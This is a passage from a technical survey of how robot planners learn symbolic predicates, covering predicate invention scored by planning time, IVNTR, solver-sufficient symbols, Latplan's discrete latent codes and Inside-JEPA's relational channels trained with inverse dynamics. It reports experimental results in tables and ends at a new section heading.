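Effect(o) contains every state in which the skill can end, and Project drops whatever X specified about the masked variables. This is a continuous counterpart of the STRIPS convention that anything not listed in an operator's effects stays unchanged, and it leads directly to STRIPS-style operators. In a simulated playroom with 33 state variables, an ordinary planner solved the resulting problem in a few milliseconds. A real robot also used its own sensor data to learn a symbol for an open cupboard door, which it needed to judge whether it could pick up the bottle inside.

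Some skills fit neither pattern. "Walk through the door you are facing" leads to a different room depending on the door, so the designer or a learning program has to split it into one skill per door. The symbols are also propositional, and the paper leaves lifted versions for later work. Most importantly, someone has to choose the skills before the method can determine the vocabulary, so a robot with a different gripper would have different starting sets and therefore different symbols.

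### Symbols that save planning time

A vocabulary can be good enough for checking plans and still make them slow to find. In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022) score a set of predicates by how long a planner would take to find a plan using them. Their system starts with the predicates that state the goals, such as `on` and `ontable`, along with a set of skills, the measured positions of all objects, and an exact model of what each action does. It then uses 50 to 200 demonstrations to work out which predicates to add.

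The bilevel planner first finds a symbolic plan, then samples the continuous details, such as where to grip a block, and checks after each step that the expected facts hold. If no details work, it tries the next symbolic plan. The ideal score for a candidate set would be the average time the planner takes on new tasks. Computing this for each set would require training several neural networks to propose the details and then running the complete planner, so the researchers estimate it instead.

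For each demonstrated task, their program runs only the symbolic search and collects several plans, eight in most of the experiments. It estimates the chance that a plan would work from its length alone:

p = (1 − ε) · ε^|n − n*|, with ε = 0.00001

Here n is the number of actions in the symbolic plan and n* the number in the demonstration. The demonstrations are close to optimal, so a shorter plan has probably left something out. A plan that is too long may work, but the search could take a long time to find it.

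The task of putting A on B with C in the way needs four actions. As the vocabulary grows, the shortest symbolic plan changes like this:

| Predicates | Shortest symbolic plan | p (about) |
|---|---|---|
| on, ontable | stack(A, B) | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| and holding | pick-up(A), stack(A, B) | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| and nothing-above | unstack(C, A), pick-up(A), stack(A, B) | 10⁻⁵ |
| and handempty | unstack(C, A), put-down(C), pick-up(A), stack(A, B) | 0.99999 |

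In an example from their own block tasks, the program added predicates with these meanings in the same order. The full score also counts the nodes that the symbolic search creates, and adds 1,000 for each attempt to fill in the details and 100,000 if no plan works. The program repeatedly adds whichever of its 200 candidates lowers the score most, and stops when none does. The candidates come from a small grammar of thresholds on single measurements, "not" and "for all".

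Silver and colleagues compared this score with other ways of choosing predicates from the same grammar. Each figure is the percentage of new tasks that the planner solved within ten seconds. Most of these tasks had more objects than the training tasks.

| How the predicates were chosen | Placing blocks along a line | Building towers | Painting | Using tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated planning time | 98.6 | 98.4 | 100 | 96.8 |
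| Prediction of the next symbolic state | 98.4 | 19.0 | 0 | 26.2 |
| Fewest applicable operators | 98.4 | 98.4 | 20.2 | 75.8 |
| By hand | 98.4 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Goal predicates only | 39.6 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is surprising because accurate prediction was the usual criterion in earlier work. Selecting for it produced good predicates but too few of them. In the tower tasks, `on`, `ontable` and `holding` were enough to predict every demonstrated change, so the program did not add `clear` or `handempty`. The demonstrations contained only successful actions and no attempts to lift a covered block, so an operator that allowed this produced no prediction errors on them. Recordings of failed attempts might well narrow the gap, but the study did not test this. In *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention*, Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues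 (2026) do use prediction errors, and they invent predicates that also compress the state, but their agent encounters its own failures because it learns while acting in a grid world.

Learning with the planning score took almost three hours for the tower tasks, compared with 13 minutes with the prediction criterion. The predicates chosen by this score also depend on the planner. With an unusual pairing of search method and heuristic, the program replaced the predicate "clear" with two others, roughly "nothing is on this block" and "this block is on no other block". On a standard problem with 36 blocks, a planner with that pairing found a plan in 12.5 seconds using the new predicates, but found none in two hours using the traditional ones. With the heuristic from the main experiments, the invented and handwritten vocabularies required almost the same amount of search.

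### Neural predicates

A grammar of thresholds can express "the fingers are open" but cannot easily express "the camera has a view of the target", which depends on several positions and angles at once. Li, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning*, keep the planning score but apply it to a pool of neural classifiers. They cannot train the classifiers on the score because it has no usable gradient, and they have no labels for predicates that do not exist yet.

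Their system, IVNTR, first guesses a predicate's effects and then learns its meaning. A guess assigns each action +1 if the action makes the predicate true, −1 if the action makes it false and 0 if the action has no effect on it. For holding, with the actions in the order unstack, pick-up, put-down, stack, the correct guess is (+1, +1, −1, −1). This guess provides training labels, since holding(C) must be false before unstack(C, A) and true after it.

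Suppose the guess is instead that pick-up and stack both make the predicate true. The state between pick-up(A) and stack(A, B) must then be labelled true because it follows pick-up, and false because it precedes stack. No classifier can satisfy both labels, so the error stays high and the system rejects the guess. Ten actions allow 59,048 guesses, not counting the one in which nothing changes. The search therefore starts with predicates that only one action affects and uses the errors to decide where to add another action. The system then uses the planning score to choose a useful subset of the remaining classifiers.

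Li and colleagues tested IVNTR in six simulated domains, on tasks with more objects than the training tasks. It solved between 53% and 93% of the tasks in each domain, and 77% on average. In a domain where the input was a cloud of 3D points for each block, it solved 79%. The older grammar solved none of the tasks in the five domains where it applied. One of the five was a block domain, but its only goal predicate was "packed", so the grammar probably had less to build new predicates from than in its original tests.

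The researchers also ran the learned planner on a real four-legged robot with an arm. It succeeded in 78% of attempts at a measuring task and 55% at a transport task, compared with 83% and 59% for a planner that an expert had engineered. Most failures came from errors in perception and localization.

In one comparison, the researchers gave the system the effects of the human-designed predicates and let it learn only the classifiers. Success on the larger block tasks fell from 82% to 63%. The human vocabulary was apparently not the best for this planner, though some of the human-designed predicates may also have been harder for a network to learn.

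IVNTR starts with the goal predicates and every relevant predicate that never changes during a task, and it learns from 500 to 2,000 demonstrations per domain. As in the earlier study, a planner with hand-designed predicates produced the demonstrations, so distinctions chosen by people had already shaped the data.

### Symbols that make the rest of the problem easy

Pan, Liu and Mao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?*, ask what is left to solve once the symbols have values. Let x stand for everything the planner must decide, including contacts and movements, and let h(x) be the cost. A map Φ gives every x a combination of symbol values, ψ. The problem then splits into a search over symbols and a smaller problem for each combination:

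min h(x) over all x = min over ψ of [ min h(x) over all x with Φ(x) = ψ ]

This equation is true of any symbols, because every x belongs to some ψ. How useful the symbols are depends on how many combinations there are and how hard each smaller problem is. Pan and colleagues call symbols solver-sufficient if they make the smaller problems easier without losing the best solution. Such a symbol describes a decision, for example that the index finger touches the object, and has no preconditions or effects.

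One of their tasks is turning a pen in a robot hand. Its 12 binary modes specify which groups of fingers are active and which parts of the pen they touch. These modes give 2¹² = 4,096 on-off patterns, although the task's rules exclude many of them. Fixing every mode leaves a linear program, with only linear equations and limits, which a computer can solve quickly. If three binary symbols were enough, there would be at most 2³ = 8 linear programs.

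However, the symbols in this method can be sums and differences of modes. With 12 modes, such a symbol could take any of 25 values from −12 to 12. The general bound on the number of combinations of values for three such symbols is 25³ = 15,625, more than the original 4,096 patterns. Using few symbols therefore saves work only if they take few values.

A mode can be left out of the search only if the solver can treat it as a fraction and still get a whole number back. This can fail even with two modes. Suppose the solver must maximize q subject to q ≤ p and p + q ≤ 1. The best whole-number value of q is 0, but a linear program returns p = q = ½, which would mean half a contact.

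Total unimodularity rules out such answers. A matrix has this property if every square matrix formed from some of its rows and columns has determinant −1, 0 or 1. Hoffman and Kruskal proved that if the constraints' limits are whole numbers, the region such a matrix defines has only whole-number corners. A linear program with a solution always has one at a corner, so allowing fractions doesn't change the best value. In the example, the two constraints have coefficients (−1, 1) and (1, 1), which give a determinant of −2, so the matrix lacks this property. If p becomes a symbol and the search fixes its value, the linear program returns q = 0 for either value of p.

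The algorithm looks for failures of this kind and repairs them. A worked example in the paper has four modes, which affect the continuous motion only through z₃ + z₄ and z₁ − z₂ + z₃ + z₄. A separate rule limits z₄ − z₃.

1. The algorithm first makes the two combinations that affect the motion into symbols. The test fails, because z₄ − z₃ and z₃ + z₄ give the determinant −2 again.
2. It rewrites the same symbols in a simpler form. Subtracting the first from the second leaves z₁ − z₂. This adds no symbol, but the test still fails.
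3. It finds the smallest part of the matrix that causes the failure and makes one of the modes involved, z₃, a symbol of its own. The symbols are now z₃, z₄ and z₁ − z₂, and the test succeeds.

These symbols have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, compared with 16 for the original modes. The search no longer has to distinguish the case where z₁ and z₂ are both off from the case where both are on. Finding the smallest set of symbols is NP-hard, so the algorithm may keep more symbols than necessary. It finished within two seconds on every task. When the researchers fixed the symbols at their values in the known optimum, the linear program recovered the optimal cost in every state they tested.

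They then compared full planners on six simulated tasks. Each entry gives the success rate over 64 trials and the speed relative to solving the whole problem without symbols. CoCo trains a network to predict all the modes at once.

| Task | Solver-sufficient symbols | CoCo | Grammar predicates | IVNTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 100%, 4.8× | 75%, 3.6× | 81%, 0.08× | 88%, 0.15× |
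| Pull a block with a hook | 100%, 3.1× | 63%, 3.2× | 69%, 0.37× | 81%, 0.22× |
| Pack a shelf | 94%, 2.8× | 75%, 1.4× | 75%, 0.16× | 75%, 0.12× |
| Turn a cube in the hand | 88%, 1.5× | 69%, 2.7× | 75%, 0.15× | 94%, 0.10× |
| Turn a cuboid | 94%, 1.3× | 81%, 1.6× | 69%, 0.13× | 75%, 0.10× |
| Turn a pen | 88%, 1.9× | 75%, 1.3× | 81%, 0.04× | 81%, 0.03× |

CoCo was sometimes faster, but it failed more often. The two predicate-invention methods were slower than using no symbols at all, even though they are meant to save planning time. But these tasks suit the new method unusually well, because they have exact piecewise-linear descriptions and most of the difficulty lies in choosing contacts. The older methods are designed for long sequences of skills with changing numbers of objects.

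### When the cost is a neural network

A planner that uses a JEPA has no constraint matrix to test. Its cost might be the latent distance to the goal after a sequence of actions, which can have many local minima. Pan and colleagues replace the determinant test with a test of whether paths can escape these minima. Along a path, the cost may rise at most τ above the lowest value reached so far. A region passes if, from every point in it, some path within this limit reaches a cost within τ of the region's lowest.

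Each symbol records whether a weighted sum of the action's numbers is above or below a threshold, so the symbols divide the space of possible actions with flat cuts. To find the cuts, the program runs many descents from random starts and links the points they visit into a graph. If it finds no low enough path out of a valley, it takes more samples in case it missed one. If it still finds none, it places a cut there. The planner later runs one descent in each region and keeps the best result.

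If every region passes and the optimizer can follow the paths, the result is within τ of the best possible cost. But the program can check only sampled points, so it may miss a ridge between two of them. In 95% of the states tested, the result was within τ of the best cost from 200 separate descents.

These experiments added symbols to a trained diffusion policy, a network that generates actions by gradually removing noise, without changing the network. On the two real-robot tasks, the success rate stayed at 75% for putting blocks into baskets of the same colour and 88% for fitting shapes through matching holes. The number of descents needed for a 99.9% chance of coming within τ of the best cost fell from 5.2 to 1.2 and from 1.7 to 1.0.

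In a simulated task of pushing an object into a given pose, the number of descents fell from 10.3 to 2.4, but the success rate also fell, from 94% to 84%. Taking 20% more samples restored the success rate, as did raising τ until the program needed no symbols. The effect of raising τ shows how much the criterion depends on what the optimizer can already do. On the same task, the number of symbols grew from 4 to 8 as the horizon grew from 4 to 16 steps, and the success rate dropped to 63%.

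The symbols therefore reduced the effort of planning in these tests but did not make it more successful. All the costs came from policies. The paper mentions world models as another possible source but does not test one, so it is still unknown whether such cuts would help a latent planner decide to move C out of the way.

### Useful to the planner, obscure to a person

In the task of placing blocks along a line, Silver and colleagues' program invented the predicate "this block is on no target" and made it a precondition for picking a block up. This precondition is wrong under the definition in *From Skills to Symbols*, because the robot can lift a block that is on a target. The precondition still helps because none of the demonstrated tasks required such a move. With this predicate and one other addition, planning was about 7.5 times as fast as with the handwritten vocabulary. Planning with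 this precondition would probably fail on a new task that required clearing a target.

None of the three criteria depends on whether people can understand the symbol. In the tower tasks, the predicate that the researchers interpret as "holding" tests whether a block's height is above 0.875. That works while the gripper carries blocks high above the table, but a block on a tall enough tower would also count as held. IVNTR gives its invented predicates names such as P2_1. P2_1 becomes true when the robot moves to look at a target or climbs onto a platform, and it must be true before the robot grasps or drops anything. A reader would have to study the operators to guess that it means "in position". The symbol z₁ − z₂ is even odder, since it is 0 both when neither contact is active and when both are.

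Some evidence suggests that useful distinctions also tend to be meaningful to people. Pan and colleagues examined 127 modes that experts had designed for pushing the T-shaped block. The modes that Pan and colleagues' symbols determined most often were also more important for success and more likely to have a clear human meaning. But because people had proposed all 127 modes, the comparison could not include useful distinctions that nobody would think of. Distinctions that are easy to recognise can also be useless to a solver. When the researchers divided an obstacle-avoidance task by clustering similar actions, the planner needed 16 descents, compared with 7 with no division and 2 with their own symbols.

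People can sometimes name a symbol afterwards. The same researchers used a vision-language model to describe the behaviour in videos from each region, for example as "pushing from outside". Choosing a region by its label then produced the requested behaviour in at least 94% of successful obstacle-avoidance trials, and in 75% to 81% when the robot had to push an object into a pose. More flexible symbols are harder to name. Curved cuts separated the valleys with fewer symbols and raised the success rate, but they were harder to interpret. A label for a region also doesn't give a person a rule to edit, such as the limit on a tower's height, and a planner that can solve its tasks without a symbol for height may not create one.

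## Learning predicates from images without labels

The predicate-inventing programs of Silver, Li and their colleagues started with separate data on each object and the predicates that state the goals. A robot may instead have only camera images of the block scene, with no labels showing where clear(A) is true. A network can easily turn these images into bits, but it is much harder to get a bit that changes when, and only when, a particular fact changes.

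Researchers have trained networks to reconstruct an image from its binary code, predict the next image's code, or identify the action taken between two images. These training signals produce quite different codes.

### Latplan

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) presented Latplan, an early system that produces symbolic plans from images without labels. It trains on pairs of images from before and after an action, without the action's name. The user sets a task by supplying images of the start and the goal. Latplan turns both into bits, runs an ordinary planner on them, and turns the states along the plan back into images. The first version worked on image versions of the 8-puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi and LightsOut, a game in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours.

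An autoencoder produces the bits. Its encoder compresses the image into a fixed number of bits, its decoder redraws the image from them, and training reduces the difference between the original and the redrawn image. Training the autoencoder to redraw the image also prevents collapse.

Simply rounding the encoder's outputs would not work. Rounding has no useful slope for training, and a decoder that has learned from fractions cannot redraw an image from zeros and ones. Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in a much longer journal article with the same title, therefore make the rounding gradual:

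z = sigmoid((l + noise) / τ)

Here l is the encoder's output for one bit, and τ is a temperature that falls from 5 to 0.5 during training. For l = 2 and no noise, z rises from 0.60 to 0.98 as τ falls. After training, a threshold replaces the formula.

Latplan also has to find operators. The simplest version makes one from each image pair. If the code changes from 0011 to 0101, the operator requires exactly 0011, adds the second bit and deletes the third. It applies in only that one state, so the planner can only recombine transitions from the training data. A second version learns to group transitions into actions and to predict the next code in new states. But it uses a black-box network, so the planner has no preconditions or effects from which to derive search guidance. Translating the network into logical rules produced files too large for modern planners.

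### Building the STRIPS rule into the network

*Learning Neural-Symbolic Descriptive Planning Models via Cube-Space Priors* (2020) introduced the solution of restricting what the predictor can learn. In Asai and colleagues' version, the network turns each bit of the current code back into an ordinary number (say, −1 for a 0 and +1 for a 1), adds a number that depends only on the action, and applies a threshold at zero.

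| The action adds | If the bit was 0 | If the bit was 1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, so 1 | 4, so 1 | add |
| −3 | −4, so 0 | −2, so 0 | delete |
| 0.5 | −0.5, so 0 | 1.5, so 1 | no change |

The same number cannot change a bit from 0 to 1 in one state and from 1 to 0 in another, so each action has a fixed add list and a fixed delete list, as in STRIPS. The encoder and this predictor train together, so the encoder must learn a code whose transitions follow this rule.

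The one exception is that the learned scale for converting bits to numbers occasionally becomes negative, so that a 0 gives the larger number. An action can then flip the bit in both directions. Latplan fixes this by splitting the action into two versions, but each additional bit of this kind in the same action doubles the number of versions. The fix usually added few actions, but in one model of Sokoban it increased the number from 1,115 to 47,451.

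An earlier method identified an action's preconditions by collecting the bits that had the same value every time the action occurred. It missed conditions such as "these two bits always differ". The later method trains a second copy of the predictor to run backwards, from the state after the action to the state before it. Whatever the action adds in this direction must have been true beforehand. The planner found more valid plans with these preconditions.

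Asai and colleagues tested Latplan on six domains: an 8-puzzle with handwritten digits, a 15-puzzle cut from a photograph of a mandrill, two versions of LightsOut, Sokoban, and a rendered scene with four blocks. Latplan learned from 5,000 or 20,000 image pairs per domain. A standard planner used the learned operators to find an optimal 14-move solution to the 15-puzzle. A plan is guaranteed to be correct only under those operators, so the researchers also wrote a program for each domain to check the resulting pictures.

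In the block domain, Latplan's learned model has 100 bits and 2,366 operators, and a typical move changes about 24 bits. The four handwritten operators from the three-block scene expand to only 32 operators when written out for four named blocks, and unstack changes five facts. The comparison is rough because Latplan's images also change with the position of a tower. Still, Latplan's bits can follow the STRIPS rule without resembling on(x, y) or clear(x). Because the bits describe the whole image, adding a fifth block requires retraining the model.

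Latplan discovers its own actions as well as its own facts. *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (2023) points out that an agent therefore cannot directly interpret or execute the plan. The pictures show what should happen, but a separate system has to work out the movements. Latplan is also hard to train outside puzzles because it needs transitions sampled evenly across the state space, and a real robot cannot easily jump to random states.

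### Bits that flip under noise

An autoencoder can reconstruct images accurately and still produce bad symbols. Asai and colleagues found that some of Latplan's bits changed at random when the same image was encoded twice, or when the image contained a little noise. The decoder had learned to ignore these bits, so the changes did not make the reconstructed images any worse.

A planner cannot ignore random bits. If one bit of the block scene's code is random, the starting arrangement has two codes, and the planner treats them as different states. It may search from both, and it may also fail to find a plan because the operators lead to one code for the goal arrangement while the goal image produced the other. Ten such bits would give up to 1,024 codes for a single arrangement.

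Part of the cause is a standard penalty in this type of autoencoder. If q is the probability that a bit is 1 for a given image, the penalty is

q log(q/ε) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − ε))

with ε normally set to 0.5. It is then smallest at q = 0.5, so a bit that the decoder does not need becomes a coin toss. With ε at 0.1, the penalty is smallest at q = 0.1, which the threshold turns into a steady 0. Unneeded bits become false instead of random, much as in the convention of writing down only the true facts. Lowering ε made the codes vary less under noise, and the model fitted its data about as well as before. But stability alone is not a sign of success, since a collapsed code is perfectly stable.

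Extra codes remain a problem in newer work. In *Neuro-Symbolic Planning under Uncertainty in Unknown Models*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained a small discrete world model on images of handwritten digits, with actions that add one, subtract one or leave the number unchanged. Ten states would be enough for this task, but the model needed room for up to 256 to learn stably.

When a discrete code works, it has a large advantage over a continuous latent state. If the predictor outputs 0.93 for a bit that should be 1, rounding removes the error before the next step. Agostinelli and Soltani (2023) report in *Learning Discrete World Models for Classical Planning Problems* that their system, DeepCubeAI, predicted thousands of steps on images of the Rubik's Cube and Sokoban without accumulating error. It solved over 99% of the test problems. Rounding is another answer to the argument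 that errors build up over long chains of predictions, and it does not require the bits to have readable meanings.

### Discrete codes without reconstruction

Redrawing the image forces the code to include details that may not matter. In the 8-puzzle of Bizzaro and Serafini (2026), in *Discrete World Models via Regularization*, every digit appears in new handwriting at each step, although only the positions of the tiles matter for planning. They remove the decoder and train a JEPA whose latent state consists of bits. Prediction alone would let this encoder collapse, so they add four penalties:

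- **Variation.** Each bit must differ between images. Its standard deviation over a batch should be close to 0.5, the value for a fair coin.
- **Pairs.** No two bits should be correlated.
- **Triples.** Three bits can be uncorrelated in pairs and still depend on one another, for example if the third is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Written as −1 and +1, these bits always have the same product, so a penalty on the average products of triples detects the dependence.
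- **Locality.** An action should flip only a few bits, for example between one and six. This is a soft version of a STRIPS operator's short lists.

In each training step, the predictor first learns from the rounded bits it will receive in use. The encoder and predictor then train together on the unrounded values, which have usable gradients.

Bizzaro and Serafini measured how much information the bits contain by training a linear probe to read the tile in each cell of the puzzle. They then removed the penalties one at a time.

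| Training | Tiles read from the current image's code | Tiles read after one predicted step |
|---|---|---|
| All four penalties | 93% | 86% |
| Without variation | 12% | 12% |
| Without pairs | 42% | 39% |
| Without triples | 56% | 53% |
| Without locality | 89% | 82% |

Guessing would give 11%, so the code collapses completely without the variation penalty. The locality penalty mattered little on clean images, but removing it on noisy ones lowered the first figure from 95% to 38%. The full method did better than three models that relied on reconstruction, on this puzzle and a second one. Reconstruction is therefore unnecessary, though adding a decoder to the four penalties often improved the results further.

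However, the probe learned from the true tile positions. It shows that the bits together contain the arrangement, but not that any single bit stands for a fact such as "tile 3 is in the corner". Some of the penalties work against familiar predicates. In the three-block scene, on(C, A) is true in 4 of the 22 possible arrangements. If all 22 are equally common, the standard deviation of on(C, A) is 0.39, so the variation penalty may penalize it for varying too little. And clear(A) is false whenever on(C, A) is true, so the two are correlated. Bits that satisfied the penalties would have to mix several facts. Latplan's bias toward false bits is closer to how people write predicates.

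Bizzaro and Serafini did not extract operators or plan with the code. They left planning for future work, along with the question of whether people can understand the learned transitions.

### Why a constant code satisfies the prediction loss

Codes for a whole image have no places for objects. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Inside-JEPA*, build those places into the latent state. Their system receives a video frame and a box around each object or hand, up to four in all. A frozen image network and the box's coordinates give each object i a feature vector eᵢ, from which the system computes a latent vector rᵢ of 32 numbers. A small network g, the relation head, then takes every ordered pair of objects and outputs several numbers between 0 and 1:

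sᵢⱼ = sigmoid(g(eᵢ, eⱼ))

These numbers are the pair's relational channels. The pairs are ordered because on(C, A) is different from on(A, C). Three blocks form 6 ordered pairs, so with 8 channels per pair there are 48 channel values. The same network g computes the channels for every pair, just as a lifted predicate applies to any pair of objects. The latent state z contains all the object vectors and all the channels, and the predictor must predict both.

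Nobody decides in advance what each channel stands for. One might expect prediction to settle this, since unstack(C, A) changes on(C, A). But a channel can satisfy the prediction loss without ever changing. In this example, it depends only on the colours of the two blocks:

| Pair | on(x, y) before unstack(C, A) | on(x, y) after | Colour channel before | Colour channel after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
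| (C, A) | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (A, C) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (B, A) | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The predictor can copy the colour channel from one state to the next without error. A channel for on(x, y) could match this only if the predictor learned the effects of every action. Learning colour instead of on(x, y) differs from ordinary collapse because different pairs still have different values, so a penalty that only requires the values to vary might not detect it.

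Resani and Shi saw a very similar result in Blocks2D, a simulated world in which actions push and lift blocks and the true relations are known. When they trained on prediction alone, the channels never switched between true and false, although the real relations did. They scored the channels by AUROC, the probability that a channel is higher for a random pair in which a relation holds than for a random pair in which it does not. Guessing gives .5 and a perfect channel gives 1. The trained channels scored .522, worse than the .641 from an untrained relation head.

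### Recovering the action from the channels

Inside-JEPA adds an inverse-dynamics loss. Another small network, h, receives only the channels from before and after the action and has to identify the action:

L = ‖P(zₜ, aₜ) − z̄ₜ₊ₖ‖² + λ · error(h(sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ), aₜ)

The first term is the usual prediction error, with the target z̄ computed by a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The weight λ is 1 throughout. If the channels depend only on colour, h receives the same numbers before and after, whether the robot unstacked C or did nothing. To reduce the second term, the channels have to change differently for different actions, as a channel for on(x, y) does.

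Zhang and colleagues use a similar loss to keep information about the robot arm in H-JEPA's latent state, and STRIPS-WM combines such a loss with discrete codes. Resani and Shi use the loss to give meaning to a chosen part of the latent state. In Blocks2D, the loss raised the score from .522 to .728.

For real video, the researchers used Something-Something V2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects. Each clip has a caption template, such as "dropping [something] into [something]", which serves as the action. People had already drawn boxes around the objects. The first test used 8,000 training clips with 40 templates and compared two frames about three to four seconds apart. It covered five relations: left of, above, overlap, inside and near. A program computed these relations from the boxes, and the researchers used the results only for scoring.

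Prediction alone scored .536. Its channels switched about as often as the true relations, but at the wrong times. With inverse dynamics, the score was .634.

Two precautions make this comparison more reliable. With enough channels and enough freedom to combine them, some combination will nearly always match a relation, so the researchers assigned a single channel to each relation and used no channel twice. They also rescored every trained model with its relation head replaced by a random, untrained one, because the head receives the coordinates of the boxes, and even a random function of two positions may correlate with whether the objects are near each other. For the prediction-only model, the random head scored .536, the same as the trained head, so training had added nothing. With inverse dynamics, the trained head scored .092 higher than the random one.

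A linear probe recovered the relations from every model's features, with scores of .86 to .93. Training on prediction alone had therefore preserved the information, but no single channel encoded it.

### Five training variants

Resani and Shi trained five variants with the same architecture, data and training budget to find out which part of the method matters. The results below are for a larger test with 65 templates, 13 relations and about 14,000 training pairs. The last column shows how often the correct action was among the top five in a planning test that used only the channels.

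| Variant | Input to the inverse-dynamics network | Relation score | Planning from channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | none | .593 | .168 |
| Shuffled labels | channels, with action labels from other clips | .539 | .184 |
| Objects only | object vectors | .608 | .209 |
| Whole state | object vectors and channels | .670 | .380 |
| Channels only | channels | .658 | .425 |

The shuffled variant has the same extra network and loss, but its action labels are wrong. It scored lower than prediction alone, so the improvement comes from correct labels rather than from the extra training signal itself.

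The objects-only variant identified the action correctly in 42% of cases, the highest rate of any variant, compared with 32% for the channels-only variant. Yet the objects-only variant's channels were hardly better than those from prediction alone, so a model can recognise actions well even when its channels mean very little. The inverse-dynamics network's input must include the channels, but it can include other information too. Several recent JEPA world models already apply inverse dynamics to the whole latent state, so adding relational channels to one of them might be enough.

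### The labels it still needs

Inside-JEPA learns without relation labels but needs many action labels. In another experiment, the predictor trained on every pair with its true action, while the inverse-dynamics loss used action labels for only some pairs.

| Pairs with labels for the inverse-dynamics loss | Gain in relation score over prediction alone |
|---|---|
| 153 (1%) | −.002 |
| 701 (5%) | +.008 |
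| 3,490 (25%) | +.047 |
| all 13,954 | +.066 |

At 5%, the gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Training without any action labels also failed, both when the objective was to tell whether two frames were in the right order and when it was to match the start of a clip with its end. The models learned both tasks, but the channels did not track the relations. The need for labels is a small problem for a robot, which can record its own commands, but a serious one for internet video.

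The action labels might also be relation labels in effect, since a caption template with the word "into" practically states the resulting relation. Resani and Shi address this with RH20T, a set of robot recordings in which each action is a list of numbers for the movement of the robot's hand and gripper. On tasks not in the training data, the score rose by .081, which is good evidence that the method does not depend on words.

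In the 65-template test, "overlap", "near" and "far" gained between .13 and .20, while "left of" gained nothing. "Left of" also never improved on real video, even though a probe could easily read it from the latent state. None of the five explanations tested held up, including too few channels and cameras that disagree about which side is left. On the captioned videos, relations improved more when their changes revealed more about the action, but this pattern did not hold on the robot recordings, so there is still no general rule for predicting which relations the method will learn.

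In the block scene, on(x, y) is a good candidate because every stacking or unstacking action changes it. The channels describe pairs, so clear(A) would have to come from a rule such as "no x is on A". A single wrong channel value could then make clear(A) wrong.

### Choosing an action for a relational goal

In the planning test, the system receives the first frame of a clip and, as the goal, the relations that hold at the end. The predictor forecasts the outcome of each of the 65 templates, and the system ranks the templates by how well the forecasts match the goal. With the 16 channels of the channels-only variant, the system ranked the correct template in the top five in 42.5% of cases. The prediction-only model, using its whole latent state, did so in 24.4% of cases. Always choosing the most common templates would succeed in 17.4%.

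Reading relations from the forecasts requires a small classifier, which must be trained on relation labels. About 140 labelled pairs were enough to reach 41.5%. With the same number, the prediction-only model fell to 17.9%, about the same as choosing the most common templates. A small number of relation labels may therefore be enough once inverse dynamics has organised the channels.

The test rather favours Inside-JEPA, because its channels were trained to reveal the same template that the system has to find. It is also much less demanding than planning how to put A on B when C is in the way. The system only chooses one caption for a clip of a few seconds, and it produces no sequence of actions for a robot to carry out. On the robot recordings, all the variants worked about equally well when the whole latent state was used, and Resani and Shi claim relational planning only for the captioned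 videos.

When the planner could use only one channel for each relation, its success rate fell from 42.5% to 33.4%. The relations are therefore spread over several channels, which is awkward for symbolic operators because an add or delete list needs one truth value per fact. Three attempts to concentrate each relation in one channel failed. One was a penalty on correlations between channels, similar to Bizzaro and Serafini's penalty on pairs. It reduced the gain in relation score to .028, which fits the suspicion that useful predicates are naturally correlated.

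### How good the channels are

A score of .634 means a channel puts two random pairs in the wrong order more than a third of the time. Thresholding such a channel would give a planner many false facts. Channels trained directly on the relation labels score .998. In the 65-template test, inverse dynamics closes only about 16% of the gap between prediction alone and that score, or 37% with a probe that combines all the channels.

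Better image encoders do not necessarily increase the gain. It fell to .042 with frozen features from V-JEPA 2. With 16 frames of video as input, it fell to .016, mainly because prediction alone had improved.

The relations are also simpler than their names suggest. "Inside" compares the objects' 2D boxes in the image, so a cup standing in front of a bowl may count as inside it. Even a perfect score on "inside" would not show that a channel represents physical containment.

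### Given, detected or discovered objects

Before training, the designer has to decide where the objects come from. Latplan avoids this decision by encoding the whole image, but this makes its operators propositional. Bizzaro and Serafini also encode the whole image in the 8-puzzle. In their second puzzle, on an 8 by 8 grid, the encoder produces three bits for each cell, so the network already contains the designers' knowledge of the grid.

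Resani and Shi compared three ways to identify the objects in a clip. In the first, people draw boxes around the objects. In the second, a detector finds the objects and a tracker follows them through the clip. In the third, a network divides the image into a fixed number of parts, called slots, without using object labels.

| Source of objects | Objects found | Same object keeps its place | Gain in relation score |
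|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes drawn by people | given | given | +.096 |
| Detector and tracker | 79% | 87% | +.061 |
| Discovered slots | 59% | 71% | +.018 |

Inverse dynamics requires each object to stay in the same slot. If a slot contains C before the action and B afterwards, its channels change even if nothing has moved, and the network is trained to attribute that change to the action. Slots performed worst in this comparison, although they need the least human help. A larger detector did not help either, and found only 50% of the objects. On the robot recordings, automatically generated boxes were correct in at most 18 of the 40 frames that the researchers checked by hand, so that experiment used boxes supplied with the data.

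The number of objects is fixed as well. The relation head can handle any pair, but the predictor takes a single vector with room for four objects, so a fifth would require a different predictor.

Reliable boxes also make the learned channels less necessary. The 13 relations in these tests are short formulas over box coordinates, so a system that has the boxes can compute them exactly without training. Learned channels would be more valuable for relations that cannot be computed from boxes, such as whether a lid is screwed on, but the tests on real video include none of these.

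## Supplying predicates through rules and vision-language models

Inside-JEPA learned its channels without relation labels, and they follow relations such as "inside" only loosely. A designer can instead choose the predicates first and then find a way to read them from images. One way is to write rules for how the predicates behave and train an encoder until its outputs obey those rules. Another is to describe each predicate in words and use a pretrained vision-language model (VLM), a network that answers questions about images, to judge whether the predicate is true.

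### Training an encoder to obey rules

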